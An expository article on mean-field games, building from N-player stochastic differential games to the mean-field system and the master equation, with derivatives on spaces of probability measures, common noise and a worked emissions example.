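# The Master Equation in Mean-Field Games and When It Can Be Solved in Closed Form

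## Games with very many players

A mean-field game is a model of strategic choice in a population so large that no single member can affect the others. Each player responds to the distribution of the population, such as how many drivers are on each road or how many households hold each level of wealth. The name comes from physics, where mean-field models describe large numbers of identical particles, though players, unlike particles, plan ahead. The master equation is a partial differential equation for the value of the game to one player, as a function of time, that player's own state and the distribution of all players' states.

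Game theorists had studied one-shot games with a continuum of players since Robert Aumann's work in the 1960s. Two groups introduced the dynamic version at about the same time. Huang, Malhamé and Caines approached it from control engineering in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2006) and called their method the Nash certainty equivalence principle. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions gave the field its current name, mean field games. Their *Jeux à champ moyen. II* (2006) announced existence and uniqueness results for games with a finite time horizon, and their *Mean field games* (2007) surveyed the approach through three examples from economics and finance.

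### The game with N players

The set-up below follows Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*. There are $N$ players. Player $i$ has a state $X_{i,t}$, a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$ that might stand for a position, a level of wealth or an inventory. The player chooses a velocity $\alpha_{i,t}$ at every moment, and noise pushes the state around as well:

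$$dX_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB^i_t .$$

Here $B^i$ is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments are independent and normal, with variance equal to the time elapsed. The players' Brownian motions are independent of each other, and such noise is called idiosyncratic. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is included only to simplify later formulas.

Over the period from $0$ to $T$, player $i$ wants to minimise the expected cost

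$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \Big(L(X_{i,t},\alpha_{i,t}) + F(X_{i,t}, m^{N,i}_t)\Big)dt + G(X_{i,T}, m^{N,i}_T)\right].$$

$L$ is the cost of moving, for instance $\tfrac12|\alpha|^2$. $F$ is a running cost and $G$ is a final cost. Both depend on where the other players are through their empirical distribution $m^{N,i}_t$, which puts a mass of $1/(N-1)$ at the state of each player other than $i$. A cost that depends only on the average state is a special case, since the distribution determines the average.

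A feedback control is a rule that gives a player's velocity as a function of the time and the current states, rather than a schedule fixed at the start. A Nash equilibrium is a set of such rules, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own rule. Player $i$'s value function $v^{N,i}(t, x_1, \dots, x_N)$ is the player's expected cost from time $t$ onwards if the states at time $t$ are $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and everyone keeps to the equilibrium. Players here minimise a cost, whereas models from finance usually maximise a utility, which reverses the signs.

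Games with many players are hard to solve because they have so many variables. The $N$ value functions solve a system of $N$ partial differential equations, called the Nash system, and each equation depends on the states of all $N$ players. The equations are coupled because what player 1 can achieve depends on how player 2 moves, which in turn depends on the gradient of player 2's value function. Twenty players on a line, with a crude grid of ten points per player, already need $10^{20}$ grid points at each time step. If the players are interchangeable, a single function $v^N(t, x_i, m^{N,i})$ gives every player's value, which removes some of the difficulty. But as Cardaliaguet and colleagues point out, that function changes with $N$, so knowing it for 100 players does not give it for 101.

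An exact Nash strategy is also hard to use in practice because, as Huang and colleagues note, it requires every agent to know the states and parameters of all the others. Computing Nash equilibria is difficult outside this class of games as well, and Laurière (2025) cites results from complexity theory on the general problem in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity*. The usual approach is to accept an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which a player who deviates alone can save at most $\varepsilon$, and to look for one where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $N$ grows.

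### State and type

Two assumptions, which Laurière calls homogeneity and anonymity, make the passage to large $N$ possible. Homogeneity means that all players have the same law of motion and cost functions. Anonymity means that each player interacts with the others only through their empirical distribution, so swapping two of them makes no difference.

Homogeneous players can still differ in state, which changes during the game. For example, two investors with the same tolerance for risk may have \$1,000 and \$1 million. If their wealth ever became equal, they would then be following the same rule from the same state. Investors with different tolerances for risk differ in type, which stays fixed throughout the game, so they may invest differently even when their wealth is equal.

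When economists call agents "heterogeneous", they usually mean that the agents' states differ. In the Aiyagari–Bewley–Huggett model, which is widely used in research on inequality, households differ in income and wealth but, in the standard version, have the same preferences and constraints. Achdou, Han and colleagues, in *Income and wealth distribution in macroeconomics*, formulated this model in continuous time as a system of partial differential equations that has the structure of a mean-field game with one type.

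The master equation is usually written for a single type of agent, but mean-field games included several types from the beginning. In the model of Huang and colleagues, each agent has a "dynamic parameter" from a finite list of $K$ values, which determines the agent's law of motion. The limiting game then has $K$ value functions and $K$ distributions, one of each per type.

### The equilibrium as a fixed point

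When $N$ is large, a player who changes strategy shifts only about $1/N$ of the mass of the empirical distribution, so each player can treat the distribution as given. The individual's problem is then no longer a game. It is the problem of a representative agent, drawn at random from the population, who faces a population distribution that changes over time. Bensoussan, Frehse and Yam (2014), in *The Master Equation in Mean Field Theory*, describe this approach as a way to bypass the large Nash game.

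The crowd, however, consists of people who solve the same problem. Carmona and Delarue (2014), in *The Master Equation for Large Population Equilibriums*, break the search for an equilibrium into three steps, which without common shocks are as follows:

1. Fix a path of distributions $m(t)$ for $0 \le t \le T$, beginning at the known initial distribution $m_0$. This is a guess at how the population will move.
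2. Solve the control problem of one agent who takes that path as given. No other player appears in it, so it is an ordinary optimisation problem.
3. Let the whole population use the resulting rule, and work out the path of distributions that it generates. Look for a guess that comes back unchanged.

A mean-field equilibrium consists of a population path and a strategy that is optimal given that path and reproduces it when all players follow the strategy. Huang and colleagues describe the equilibrium as a fixed point of two maps applied in succession. The first, the best-response map, takes a path to a strategy, and the second takes that strategy to the path it produces.

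*A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) illustrates the idea with a one-shot game. Each player picks a point $x$ on the line and has cost $\tfrac12 x^2 + \log m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is the density of players there. Players therefore prefer points that are close to the origin and less crowded. Suppose they expect a normal distribution centred at the origin. If its variance is below 1, the centre is so crowded that the cost falls with distance, and everyone wants to move outwards. If its variance is above 1, the cost rises with distance, and everyone wants to be at the origin. In both cases, the players' choices would not produce the distribution they expected. In equilibrium, all occupied points must have the same cost, so $\tfrac12 x^2 + \log m(x)$ is constant and $m(x)$ is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$, which gives the standard normal density.

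### The mean-field system

In the dynamic game, steps 2 and 3 each become a differential equation. Write $u(t,x)$ for the lowest cost that the agent can expect from time $t$ onwards, starting in state $x$, when the population follows the path $m$. Over a short time $h$, the agent pays $h\,(L + F)$ and then continues from a new state. Optimal behaviour therefore requires

$$u(t,x) \approx \min_\alpha \Big\{ h\big[L(x,\alpha) + F(x,m(t))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[u(t+h,\; x + \alpha h + \sqrt{2}\,(B_{t+h}-B_t))\big]\Big\}.$$

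Itô's formula, the chain rule for random paths, turns the expectation into $u + h(\partial_t u + \alpha\cdot Du + \Delta u)$ for small $h$. $Du$ is the gradient of $u$ in $x$, and $\Delta u$, the sum of its second derivatives, comes from the noise. Cancel $u$, divide by $h$, and collect the terms that involve $\alpha$ in the Hamiltonian $H(x,p) = \sup_\alpha\{-\alpha\cdot p - L(x,\alpha)\}$. The result is the first of the two equations of the mean-field system:

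$$-\partial_t u - \Delta u + H(x, Du) = F(x, m(t)), \qquad u(T,x) = G(x, m(T)),$$

$$\partial_t m - \Delta m - \mathrm{div}\big(m\, D_pH(x,Du)\big) = 0, \qquad m(0) = m_0 .$$

The first is a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. It runs backward in time because the agent knows the cost of each final state and works back from there. Its solution $u$ also gives the optimal feedback, $\alpha^*(t,x) = -D_pH(x,Du(t,x))$, where $D_pH$ is the gradient of $H$ in its second argument. If moving costs $\tfrac12|\alpha|^2$, then $H = \tfrac12|p|^2$ and $\alpha^* = -Du$, so the agent moves in the direction in which the value function decreases fastest, and moves faster where it is steeper.

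The second is a Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how the population's distribution evolves forward in time from $m_0$. The divergence term moves mass with velocity $\alpha^*$, and the Laplacian $\Delta m$ spreads it out. Idiosyncratic noise therefore has a smooth, deterministic effect on the population, although each member's path is random.

The two equations must be solved together because the value depends on the future of the population through $F$ and $G$, and the population's movement depends on the value through $Du$. One boundary condition is at time $0$ and the other is at time $T$, so a solver cannot simply step through time from one end to the other. The obvious procedure alternates between the two equations. Laurière notes that it typically converges when a round trip is a strict contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor. This is not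 guaranteed in many models, and researchers then average over successive rounds or smooth the best response.

Existence is easier to prove than convergence. Cardaliaguet proves existence for the quadratic Hamiltonian when $F$ and $G$ are bounded and Lipschitz, with some further smoothness of $G$ and $m_0$. The proof treats the round trip as a continuous map on a compact, convex set of paths. Schauder's theorem then gives at least one fixed point, but uniqueness needs further conditions on the costs.

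Under suitable conditions, if all $N$ players in the finite game use the mean-field rule $\alpha^*$, their strategies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, with $\varepsilon$ tending to zero as $N$ grows. To follow the rule, each player needs to know only the time and their own state.

### Why one path of distributions is too little

The system starts from one distribution $m_0$, and $u(t,x)$ gives the value of the game only along the path that the population follows from $m_0$. If a tax moves wealth from the richest households to the poorest, the population leaves that path. The old $u$ then no longer gives the value of the game, even for a household in the middle whose own wealth is unchanged. Finding the new value requires solving the whole system again from the new distribution, and the same is true for every other distribution of interest.

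Solving the system for every starting time $t_0$ and starting distribution $m_0$ defines a function $U(t_0, x, m_0)$, the value $u(t_0,x)$ when the population starts from $m_0$ at time $t_0$. This function is well defined if each pair $(t_0, m_0)$ leads to a single equilibrium. Along any equilibrium path $m(t)$, $u(t,x) = U(t,x,m(t))$, so each solution of the system gives the values of $U$ along one path of distributions.

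Without further noise, $U$ would be a convenience, a table of answers to many separate problems. Common noise makes it much more than that. Shocks such as a recession or a fall in the stock market strike everybody together, and the model represents them by a second Brownian motion $W$, the same for all players:

$$dX_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t}\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dB^i_t + \sqrt{2\beta}\,dW_t ,$$

where $\beta \ge 0$ sets the strength of the common noise. A small calculation brings out the difference. Put everyone at the origin of the line and let nobody steer. The average state at time $t$ is

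$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N B^i_t + \sqrt{2\beta}\,W_t .$$

The first term has variance $2t/N$, which tends to zero as the number of players $N$ grows. The second has variance $2\beta t$ for every $N$, so the population distribution $m_t$ is still random in the limit. It is the distribution of a typical player's state conditional on the path of $W$ up to time $t$.

With common shocks, an agent cannot plan against a single forecast of the population, and both equations of the mean-field system become stochastic. The backward equation is especially awkward because the value at time $T$ must equal $G(x, m_T)$, which depends on every common shock up to $T$, yet the value at an earlier time $t$ may depend only on shocks that have already happened. Cardaliaguet and colleagues meet both requirements by adding a third unknown, a random vector field that corrects the value as shocks arrive. The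 description is simpler with $U$, because the random value at time $t$ is $U(t,x,m_t)$, where $U$ is a non-random function and all the randomness comes in through $m_t$. Carmona and Delarue call such a function a decoupling field because it expresses the backward unknown in terms of the forward one. Economists, notably Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, have long worked on the same problem under the name of aggregate shocks.

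The partial differential equation for $U$ is the master equation, which Lions introduced in his lectures at the Collège de France. Physicists use the same name for a forward equation for the probabilities of a random system's possible configurations. In a mean-field game, the physicists' equation would govern the probability law of the random distribution $m_t$. The unknown in Lions's equation is a player's value, and the equation runs backward from the final cost. Cardaliaguet and colleagues describe the two equations as dual, roughly as the Fokker-Planck equation for a single particle is dual to the backward equation for its expected costs.

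## How to differentiate with respect to a probability distribution

The function $U(t,x,m)$ has ordinary derivatives in $t$ and $x$, since the time $t$ is a number and the state $x$ is a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The third argument, $m$, is a probability distribution, so the derivative in $m$ needs a separate definition.

Partial derivatives are a problem even when there are only three possible states, with shares $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ that add up to 1. Taking a partial derivative in $m_1$ means raising $m_1$ while holding the other two shares fixed, but the shares would then add up to more than 1 and no longer form a distribution. Any mass added to one state has to come from the others. On a line, there are infinitely many places to take mass from and to put it, so no finite list of partial derivatives covers every way of moving it.

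There are also two ways to change a distribution slightly. Bertucci (2026), in *Analysis on spaces of measures*, calls a change vertical if it adds and removes mass, and horizontal if it moves existing mass. A city's income distribution changes vertically if 1% of households leave and others with different incomes arrive, and horizontally if every household gets a small raise. The flat derivative, which some papers call the linear derivative, measures the effect of vertical changes, and the Lions derivative measures the effect of horizontal changes. Bertucci considers the variety of names a large source of confusion for newcomers, because only some of them refer to the same object.

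### The Wasserstein distance

The usual setting is $\mathcal{P}_2(\mathbb{R}^d)$, the set of distributions with a finite second moment, $\int |y|^2\,dm(y) < \infty$. It includes normal distributions but not Pareto distributions with a tail exponent of 2 or less.

To measure how far apart two such distributions are, think of $m$ as a pile of sand that has to be reshaped into $m'$. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much sand goes from each point $y$ to each point $z$, and moving a unit of sand costs the square of the distance. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest possible total cost:

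$$W_2(m,m') = \inf_{\pi}\left(\int |y-z|^2\,d\pi(y,z)\right)^{1/2}.$$

If everyone in a population moves by the same vector $c$, the new distribution is at Wasserstein distance $|c|$ from the old one. The total variation distance compares the mass at each point and ignores how far apart the points are, so it equals 2 between a point mass at 0 and a point mass at $h \neq 0$, however small $h$ is.

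The squared cost also makes the Wasserstein distance sensitive to small groups that are far away. Suppose a share $1/n$ of a population is at $\sqrt{n}$ and everyone else is at the origin. As $n$ grows, the average of any bounded continuous function tends to its value at the origin, but the variance tends to 1. The Wasserstein distance from these distributions to the point mass at the origin is 1 for every $n$, so they do not converge to it in $W_2$. As Bertucci explains, convergence in $W_2$ requires the second moments to converge too. The variance is therefore a continuous function on $\mathcal{P}_2$, which is useful in games with quadratic costs.

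### The flat derivative

The mixture $(1-s)m + sm'$ describes a population in which newcomers drawn from $m'$ have replaced a random share $s$ of the residents. Cardaliaguet and colleagues define the flat derivative of $U$ as a continuous function $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)$ that satisfies, for all $m$ and $m'$,

$$\lim_{s\to 0^+}\frac{U((1-s)m+sm')-U(m)}{s} = \int \frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)\,d(m'-m)(y).$$

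Adding up these small changes along the way from $m$ to $m'$ gives the integral formula

$$U(m')-U(m) = \int_0^1\!\!\int \frac{\delta U}{\delta m}\big((1-s)m+sm',\,y\big)\,d(m'-m)(y)\,ds .$$

They work with periodic states, for which the integrals are always finite. On $\mathcal{P}_2(\mathbb{R}^d)$, the derivative must also grow no faster than $|y|^2$.

These formulas determine the flat derivative only up to a constant. Since $m'-m$ has total mass zero, adding the same number to $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)$ at every $y$ leaves the integrals unchanged. The usual convention is to choose the constant so that

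$$\int \frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)\,dm(y) = 0 .$$

With this choice, $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)$ is the rate at which $U$ changes when newcomers at $y$ replace a small random share of the population. For a model of road traffic, *Lipschitz Stability Estimates for Master Fields with Measure-Variable Regularity* (2026) interprets $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(t,x,m,y)$ as how a change in traffic around $y$ affects the value of a driver at $x$.

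### The Lions derivative

The Lions derivative is the gradient of the flat derivative in $y$:

$$D_mU(m,y) = D_y\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y).$$

The undetermined constant disappears, and for each $y$ the result is a vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$. To see why this gradient measures the effect of moving people, push everyone at $y$ to $y+h\phi(y)$, where $\phi$ is a bounded vector field and $h$ is small, and call the new distribution $m_h$. To first order in $h$,

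$$U(m_h)-U(m) \approx \int \Big[\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}\big(m,y+h\phi(y)\big)-\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)\Big]dm(y) \approx h\int D_mU(m,y)\cdot\phi(y)\,dm(y).$$

Each person leaves $y$ and arrives at $y + h\phi(y)$, and the effect of that move is the difference between the flat derivatives at the two points.

A function can respond smoothly to newcomers and still have no Lions derivative. Consider the share of households below a poverty line. If newcomers replace 1% of the population, this share changes by at most one percentage point. But its flat derivative, if we allow flat derivatives to be discontinuous, jumps at the poverty line and has no gradient there. A tiny raise can lift a household just below the line over it, which lowers the count by one.

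### Lions' approach through random variables

Lions originally defined the derivative in another way. Take a probability space rich enough to carry a random variable with any given distribution, and define

$$\tilde U(X) = U(\text{law of } X).$$

This step, called lifting, replaces a function of a distribution with a function of a random variable. Unlike distributions, random variables can be freely added and scaled. Those with a finite second moment form a Hilbert space, which has the inner product $\mathbb{E}[X\cdot Y]$, so the standard definition of a gradient applies:

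$$\tilde U(X+\varepsilon Y) = \tilde U(X) + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\tilde U(X)\cdot Y\big] + o(\varepsilon).$$

Because $\tilde U$ depends only on the law of $X$, the gradient of $\tilde U$ at $X$ is a function of $X$, written $\partial_\mu U(m)(X)$, where $\partial_\mu U(m)$ is the same function for every $X$ with law $m$.

For smooth functions, $\partial_\mu U$ and $D_mU$ agree. One direction follows because adding $\varepsilon Y$ to $X$ moves people, much as the vector field did above. On $\mathbb{R}^d$, according to *Well-Posedness for Some Non-Linear Diffusion Processes and Related PDE* (2018), they agree if the flat derivative's gradient in $y$ is jointly continuous and grows at most linearly.

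In the other direction, one has to show that $\partial_\mu U(m)$ is a gradient. Cardaliaguet and colleagues do this by moving the population along a flow that leaves its density unchanged. $U$ depends only on the distribution, so it stays constant along the flow. It follows that $\partial_\mu U(m)$ is orthogonal to every divergence-free vector field and is therefore a gradient.

Lifting suits mean-field games because, as Carmona and Delarue note, the distributions in them already arise as laws of random variables. *A Probabilistic Approach to Classical Solutions of the Master Equation* (Chassagneux, Crisan and Delarue, 2014) uses lifting to study how smooth $U$ is, by perturbing the random initial state of the population and following the perturbation through the equations for the equilibrium.

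### Three examples

Let the state be one-dimensional, and write $\bar m$ for the mean of $m$ and $V$ for its variance.

The mean of the mixture $(1-s)m+sm'$ is $(1-s)\bar m+s\bar m'$. Its derivative in $s$ is $\bar m'-\bar m = \int y\,d(m'-m)(y)$, so the flat derivative of the mean is $y$ plus a constant, and the convention makes it $y-\bar m$. By the chain rule, the flat derivative of the squared mean is $2\bar m(y-\bar m)$. For the variance, take $m'$ to be a point mass at $y$. The mixture then has variance $(1-s)V+s(1-s)(y-\bar m)^2$, where $V$ is the variance of $m$, and the derivative at $s=0$ is $(y-\bar m)^2-V$.

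| Function of $m$ | Flat derivative at $y$ | Lions derivative at $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, $\bar m$ | $y-\bar m$ | $1$ |
| Squared mean, $\bar m^2$ | $2\bar m\,(y-\bar m)$ | $2\bar m$ |
| Variance, $V$ | $(y-\bar m)^2-V$ | $2(y-\bar m)$ |

The Lions derivative of $\int k\,dm$ is the gradient of $k$, a rule that *Higher order Lions-Taylor expansions* (2023) gives as its first example. The mean is the case $k(x)=x$. For the variance, the lifted function is $\mathbb{E}[X^2]-(\mathbb{E}X)^2$. Its derivative in the direction $Y$ is $2\mathbb{E}[XY]-2\,\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[2(X-\mathbb{E}X)\,Y]$, so its gradient is $2(X-\mathbb{E}X)$.

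The flat and Lions derivatives of the variance can have opposite signs. For example, when $\bar m=0$ and $V=1$, the flat derivative at $y=0.5$ is $-0.75$, because mass added there is closer to the mean than the mass it replaces typically is. The Lions derivative at the same point is $+1$, because moving the mass there upwards takes it further from the mean.

### The link with finite games

Let $m^N_{\boldsymbol{x}}$ be the empirical distribution of $N$ players at $x_1,\dots,x_N$, with mass $1/N$ on each, and let $u^N(x_1,\dots,x_N)=U(m^N_{\boldsymbol{x}})$. Moving player $j$ alone moves a share $1/N$ of the population, so

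$$D_{x_j}u^N = \frac1N\,D_mU(m^N_{\boldsymbol{x}},x_j).$$

For the variance, differentiating $\frac1N\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$ directly in $x_j$ gives $\frac2N(x_j-\bar x)$, which agrees with the table. In the game, each player faces the distribution of the other $N-1$ players, so the factor is $1/(N-1)$.

Second derivatives need one more definition. Hold $y$ fixed, so that $D_mU(m,y)$ depends only on $m$, and take its Lions derivative at a point $y'$. The result is the matrix $D^2_{mm}U(m,y,y')$. It is $0$ for the mean, $2$ for the squared mean and $-2$ for the variance. Cardaliaguet and colleagues obtain

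$$D^2_{x_jx_j}u^N=\frac1N D_yD_mU(m^N_{\boldsymbol{x}},x_j)+\frac1{N^2}D^2_{mm}U(m^N_{\boldsymbol{x}},x_j,x_j),$$

$$D^2_{x_jx_k}u^N=\frac1{N^2}D^2_{mm}U(m^N_{\boldsymbol{x}},x_j,x_k)\quad\text{for } j\neq k .$$

They also state that the second flat derivative is symmetric in $y$ and $y'$. Under their convention for the constant, this is false for the squared mean, whose second flat derivative is $2(y-2\bar m)(y'-\bar m)$. The error does not affect $D^2_{mm}U$, which is 2 in either order of differentiation.

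### The chain rule along a moving population

Suppose that each player at $y$ moves with velocity $b(t,y)$ and is subject to idiosyncratic noise $\sqrt2\,dB^i_t$. The population then follows the Fokker-Planck equation $\partial_t m=\Delta m-\mathrm{div}(mb)$. The rate of change of $U(m(t))$ is the integral of $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}$ against $\partial_t m$, and integration by parts moves the derivatives from $m$ onto $U$:

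$$\frac{d}{dt}U(m(t))=\int\Big[\mathrm{div}_y D_mU(m(t),y)+D_mU(m(t),y)\cdot b(t,y)\Big]dm(t,y).$$

The divergence term comes from the noise and equals 2 for the variance. If nobody steers, the variance therefore grows at rate 2, as it should for paths of $\sqrt2B^i_t$. If everyone steers towards the mean at a speed equal to their distance from it, then $dV/dt=2-2V$, and the variance converges to 1.

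With common noise $\sqrt{2\beta}\,dW_t$, the distribution $m_t$ is random, and the chain rule becomes a version of Itô's formula:

$$\begin{aligned} dU(m_t)=\Big\{&\int\big[(1+\beta)\,\mathrm{div}_yD_mU+D_mU\cdot b\big]dm_t(y)\\ &+\beta\iint \mathrm{Tr}\,D^2_{mm}U(m_t,y,y')\,dm_t(y)\,dm_t(y')\Big\}dt+\sqrt{2\beta}\int D_mU\,dm_t(y)\cdot dW_t . \end{aligned}$$

We can see from the finite game why the second derivative in $m$ appears only when there is a common shock. In Itô's formula, the second derivative in the positions of players $j$ and $k$ contributes only if their shocks are correlated. If the shocks are independent, only the $N$ pairs with $j=k$ remain. Each contributes a term in $D^2_{mm}U$ with weight $1/N^2$, so their sum vanishes as $N$ grows. A common shock correlates all $N^2$ pairs, and their sum tends to the double integral.

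The variance provides a check, because a common shock shifts everyone equally and should not affect how spread out they are. With $b=0$, the first integral is $2(1+\beta)$ and the double integral contributes $-2\beta$, which leaves 2, the same rate as before. The random term is zero because deviations from the mean average to zero.

A player's value also depends on the player's own state $X_t$. If the player moves with velocity $\alpha_t$ while the population moves with velocity $b$, the expected rate of change of $U(t,X_t,m_t)$ is

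$$\begin{aligned} &\partial_tU+\alpha_t\cdot D_xU+(1+\beta)\Delta_xU+\int\big[(1+\beta)\,\mathrm{div}_yD_mU+D_mU\cdot b\big]dm_t(y)\\ &\quad+\beta\iint\mathrm{Tr}\,D^2_{mm}U\,dm_t(y)\,dm_t(y')+2\beta\int\mathrm{div}_x D_mU\,dm_t(y). \end{aligned}$$

The last term contains the mixed derivative in $x$ and $m$. It arises because the same shock $dW_t$ moves both the player and the population, and it disappears when $\beta=0$. For example, suppose $U=(x-\bar m)^2$, the squared gap between a player and the average, and no player controls their motion. The second derivative in $x$ contributes $2(1+\beta)$, the second derivative in $m$ contributes $2\beta$, and the mixed term contributes $-4\beta$, so the total is 2 for every $\beta$. Without the mixed term, the total would be $2+4\beta$, which would wrongly imply that a shock that moves everyone equally widens the gap.

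Carmona and Delarue prove this chain rule by lifting. Later papers extend it to random functions. One of them, *Itō and Itō-Wentzell chain rule for flows of conditional laws* (2024), applies the extended rule to control problems with common noise. In a mean-field game, a player's value must fall on average at the rate the player incurs running costs. Applying the chain rule to this condition gives the master equation.

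## The master equation, term by term

The unknown in the master equation, $U(t,x,m)$, is the lowest cost that a player in state $x$ can expect from time $t$ onwards if the population has distribution $m$ at time $t$ and follows its equilibrium from then on. In symbols,

$$U(t,x,m)=\inf_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\int_t^T\Big(L(X_s,\alpha_s)+F(X_s,m_s)\Big)ds+G(X_T,m_T)\right],\qquad X_t=x,\quad m_t=m,$$

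where $m_s$ is the equilibrium path that starts from $m$ at time $t$. The path is random if there is common noise. The player chooses $\alpha$, and the path $m_s$ is the same whatever the player chooses. The state $x$ can also be one that nobody in the population occupies. For example, $U$ gives the expected cost of a household with \$1 million in a population where everyone else has \$1,000.

This definition needs a unique equilibrium from each $t$ and $m$, and *The global well-posedness for master equations of mean field games of controls* (2026) states the same condition for the master equation. Suppose a crowd at the origin has to end up on the left or the right, and everybody wants to be where the others are. Both outcomes are equilibria. A player who starts slightly to the right of the crowd has a lower cost if the crowd goes right, so $t$, $x$ and $m$ do not determine that player's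 cost.

Players must also be able to react to their current state. Mou and Zhang (2019), in *Wellposedness of Second Order Master Equations for Mean Field Games*, warn against open-loop controls, which depend on the path of the noise rather than the state. With such controls, the game is generally time-inconsistent, and its value may not satisfy the master equation even when the equilibrium is unique.

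### Deriving the equation without common noise

Players minimise costs throughout, and a utility counts as a negative cost. As before, $H(x,p)=\sup_\alpha\{-\alpha\cdot p-L(x,\alpha)\}$.

The derivation starts from the principle of dynamic programming. Over a short time $h$ the player pays the running cost, and then faces the same kind of problem from a new state and a new population:

$$U(t,x,m)=\inf_\alpha\ \mathbb{E}\left[\int_t^{t+h}\Big(L(X_s,\alpha_s)+F(X_s,m_s)\Big)ds+U(t+h,X_{t+h},m_{t+h})\right].$$

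Uniqueness also matters here. The rest of an equilibrium path, from time $t+h$ onwards, is itself an equilibrium starting from $m_{t+h}$. If that equilibrium is unique, it must be the one that defines $U(t+h,\cdot,m_{t+h})$. Carmona and Delarue use this argument heuristically and leave a rigorous proof open.

Subtract $U(t,x,m)$ from both sides, divide by $h$ and let $h$ tend to zero. The result is that the running cost plus the expected rate of change of $U$ has a minimum of zero over $\alpha$. The chain rule along a moving population gives the rate of change, once we know the velocity $b(t,y)$ of the other players. A player at $y$ solves the same problem as a player at $x$, so in equilibrium

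$$b(t,y)=-D_pH\big(y,D_xU(t,y,m)\big).$$

Putting this into the chain rule gives

$$\begin{aligned}0=\ &\partial_tU+\Delta_xU+F(x,m)+\min_\alpha\big\{\alpha\cdot D_xU+L(x,\alpha)\big\}\\&+\int\Big[\mathrm{div}_yD_mU(t,x,m,y)-D_mU(t,x,m,y)\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xU(t,y,m)\big)\Big]dm(y).\end{aligned}$$

The minimum is $-H(x,D_xU)$. Changing all the signs then gives the master equation without common noise:

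$$\begin{aligned}&-\partial_tU-\Delta_xU+H(x,D_xU)-\int\mathrm{div}_yD_mU(t,x,m,y)\,dm(y)\\&\quad+\int D_mU(t,x,m,y)\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xU(t,y,m)\big)\,dm(y)=F(x,m),\end{aligned}$$

with the final condition $U(T,x,m)=G(x,m)$. Cardaliaguet and colleagues call it the first-order master equation because it contains only first derivatives in $m$, although it has second derivatives in $x$ and $y$.

A small example puts a number on each term. Let the state $x$ of a firm be its net emissions, which can be negative. Changing them at speed $\alpha$ costs $\tfrac12\alpha^2$, so $H=\tfrac12p^2$. There is no running cost $F$, and at time $T$ each firm pays

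$$G(x,m)=\tfrac12x^2+k\bar m .$$

The first part is a penalty for missing a target of zero, and the second is the damage from average emissions $\bar m$. Write $\tau=T-t$ for the time left. No firm can affect the average, so each one minimises its own penalty and adjustment costs, which leads it to change its emissions at speed $-x/(1+\tau)$. The average then falls to $\bar m/(1+\tau)$ by time $T$, and

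$$U(t,x,m)=\frac{x^2}{2(1+\tau)}+\log(1+\tau)+\frac{k\bar m}{1+\tau}.$$

| Term | What it accounts for | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $-\partial_tU$ | Less time remains | $-\frac{x^2}{2(1+\tau)^2}+\frac{1}{1+\tau}-\frac{k\bar m}{(1+\tau)^2}$ |
| $-\Delta_xU$ | Random shocks to the player's own state | $-\frac{1}{1+\tau}$ |
| $H(x,D_xU)$ | The player's own optimal choice, including its cost | $\frac{x^2}{2(1+\tau)^2}$ |
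| $-\int\mathrm{div}_yD_mU\,dm$ | Idiosyncratic shocks spread the population out | $0$ |
| $\int D_mU\cdot D_pH\,dm$ | Everyone else's optimal choices move the population | $\frac{k\bar m}{(1+\tau)^2}$ |

The five values add up to zero, which is $F$. The spreading term vanishes because the firms care only about the average emissions of the others. It would be nonzero if, for example, the damage depended on the variance of those emissions.

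### The full equation

With common noise of strength $\beta$, the same steps with the longer chain rule lead to

$$\begin{aligned}&-\partial_tU-(1+\beta)\Delta_xU+H(x,D_xU)\\&-(1+\beta)\int\mathrm{div}_yD_mU\,dm(y)+\int D_mU\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xU(t,y,m)\big)\,dm(y)\\&-2\beta\int\mathrm{div}_xD_mU\,dm(y)-\beta\iint\mathrm{Tr}\,D^2_{mm}U(t,x,m,y,y')\,dm(y)\,dm(y')=F(x,m),\end{aligned}$$

again with $U(T,x,m)=G(x,m)$. Where the arguments of $D_mU$ are missing, they are $(t,x,m,y)$.

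Common noise has four effects on the equation:

- It shakes the player's own state, which adds $-\beta\Delta_xU$ to the term from the player's idiosyncratic noise.
- It shakes each other player, which adds $-\beta\int\mathrm{div}_yD_mU\,dm$.
- It moves the player and the population in the same direction at the same moment. The mixed term $-2\beta\int\mathrm{div}_xD_mU\,dm$ accounts for this.
- It moves any two other players together, which produces the double integral. Since this contains a second derivative in $m$, the equation is now of second order in the distribution.

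In the emissions example, only the first of these is nonzero, and all it does is change $\log(1+\tau)$ to $(1+\beta)\log(1+\tau)$. The terms in $\beta$ sum to zero whenever $U$ depends on $x$ and $m$ only through the gap $x-\bar m$, as in the earlier squared-gap example.

According to Cardaliaguet and colleagues, many equations on spaces of distributions came before the master equation, but none was nonlocal, nonlinear and second-order at once. *Local Well-posedness of General Mean Field Game Master Equations* (Mou, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) describes it as a generalisation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation that adds the population's distribution as a state variable.

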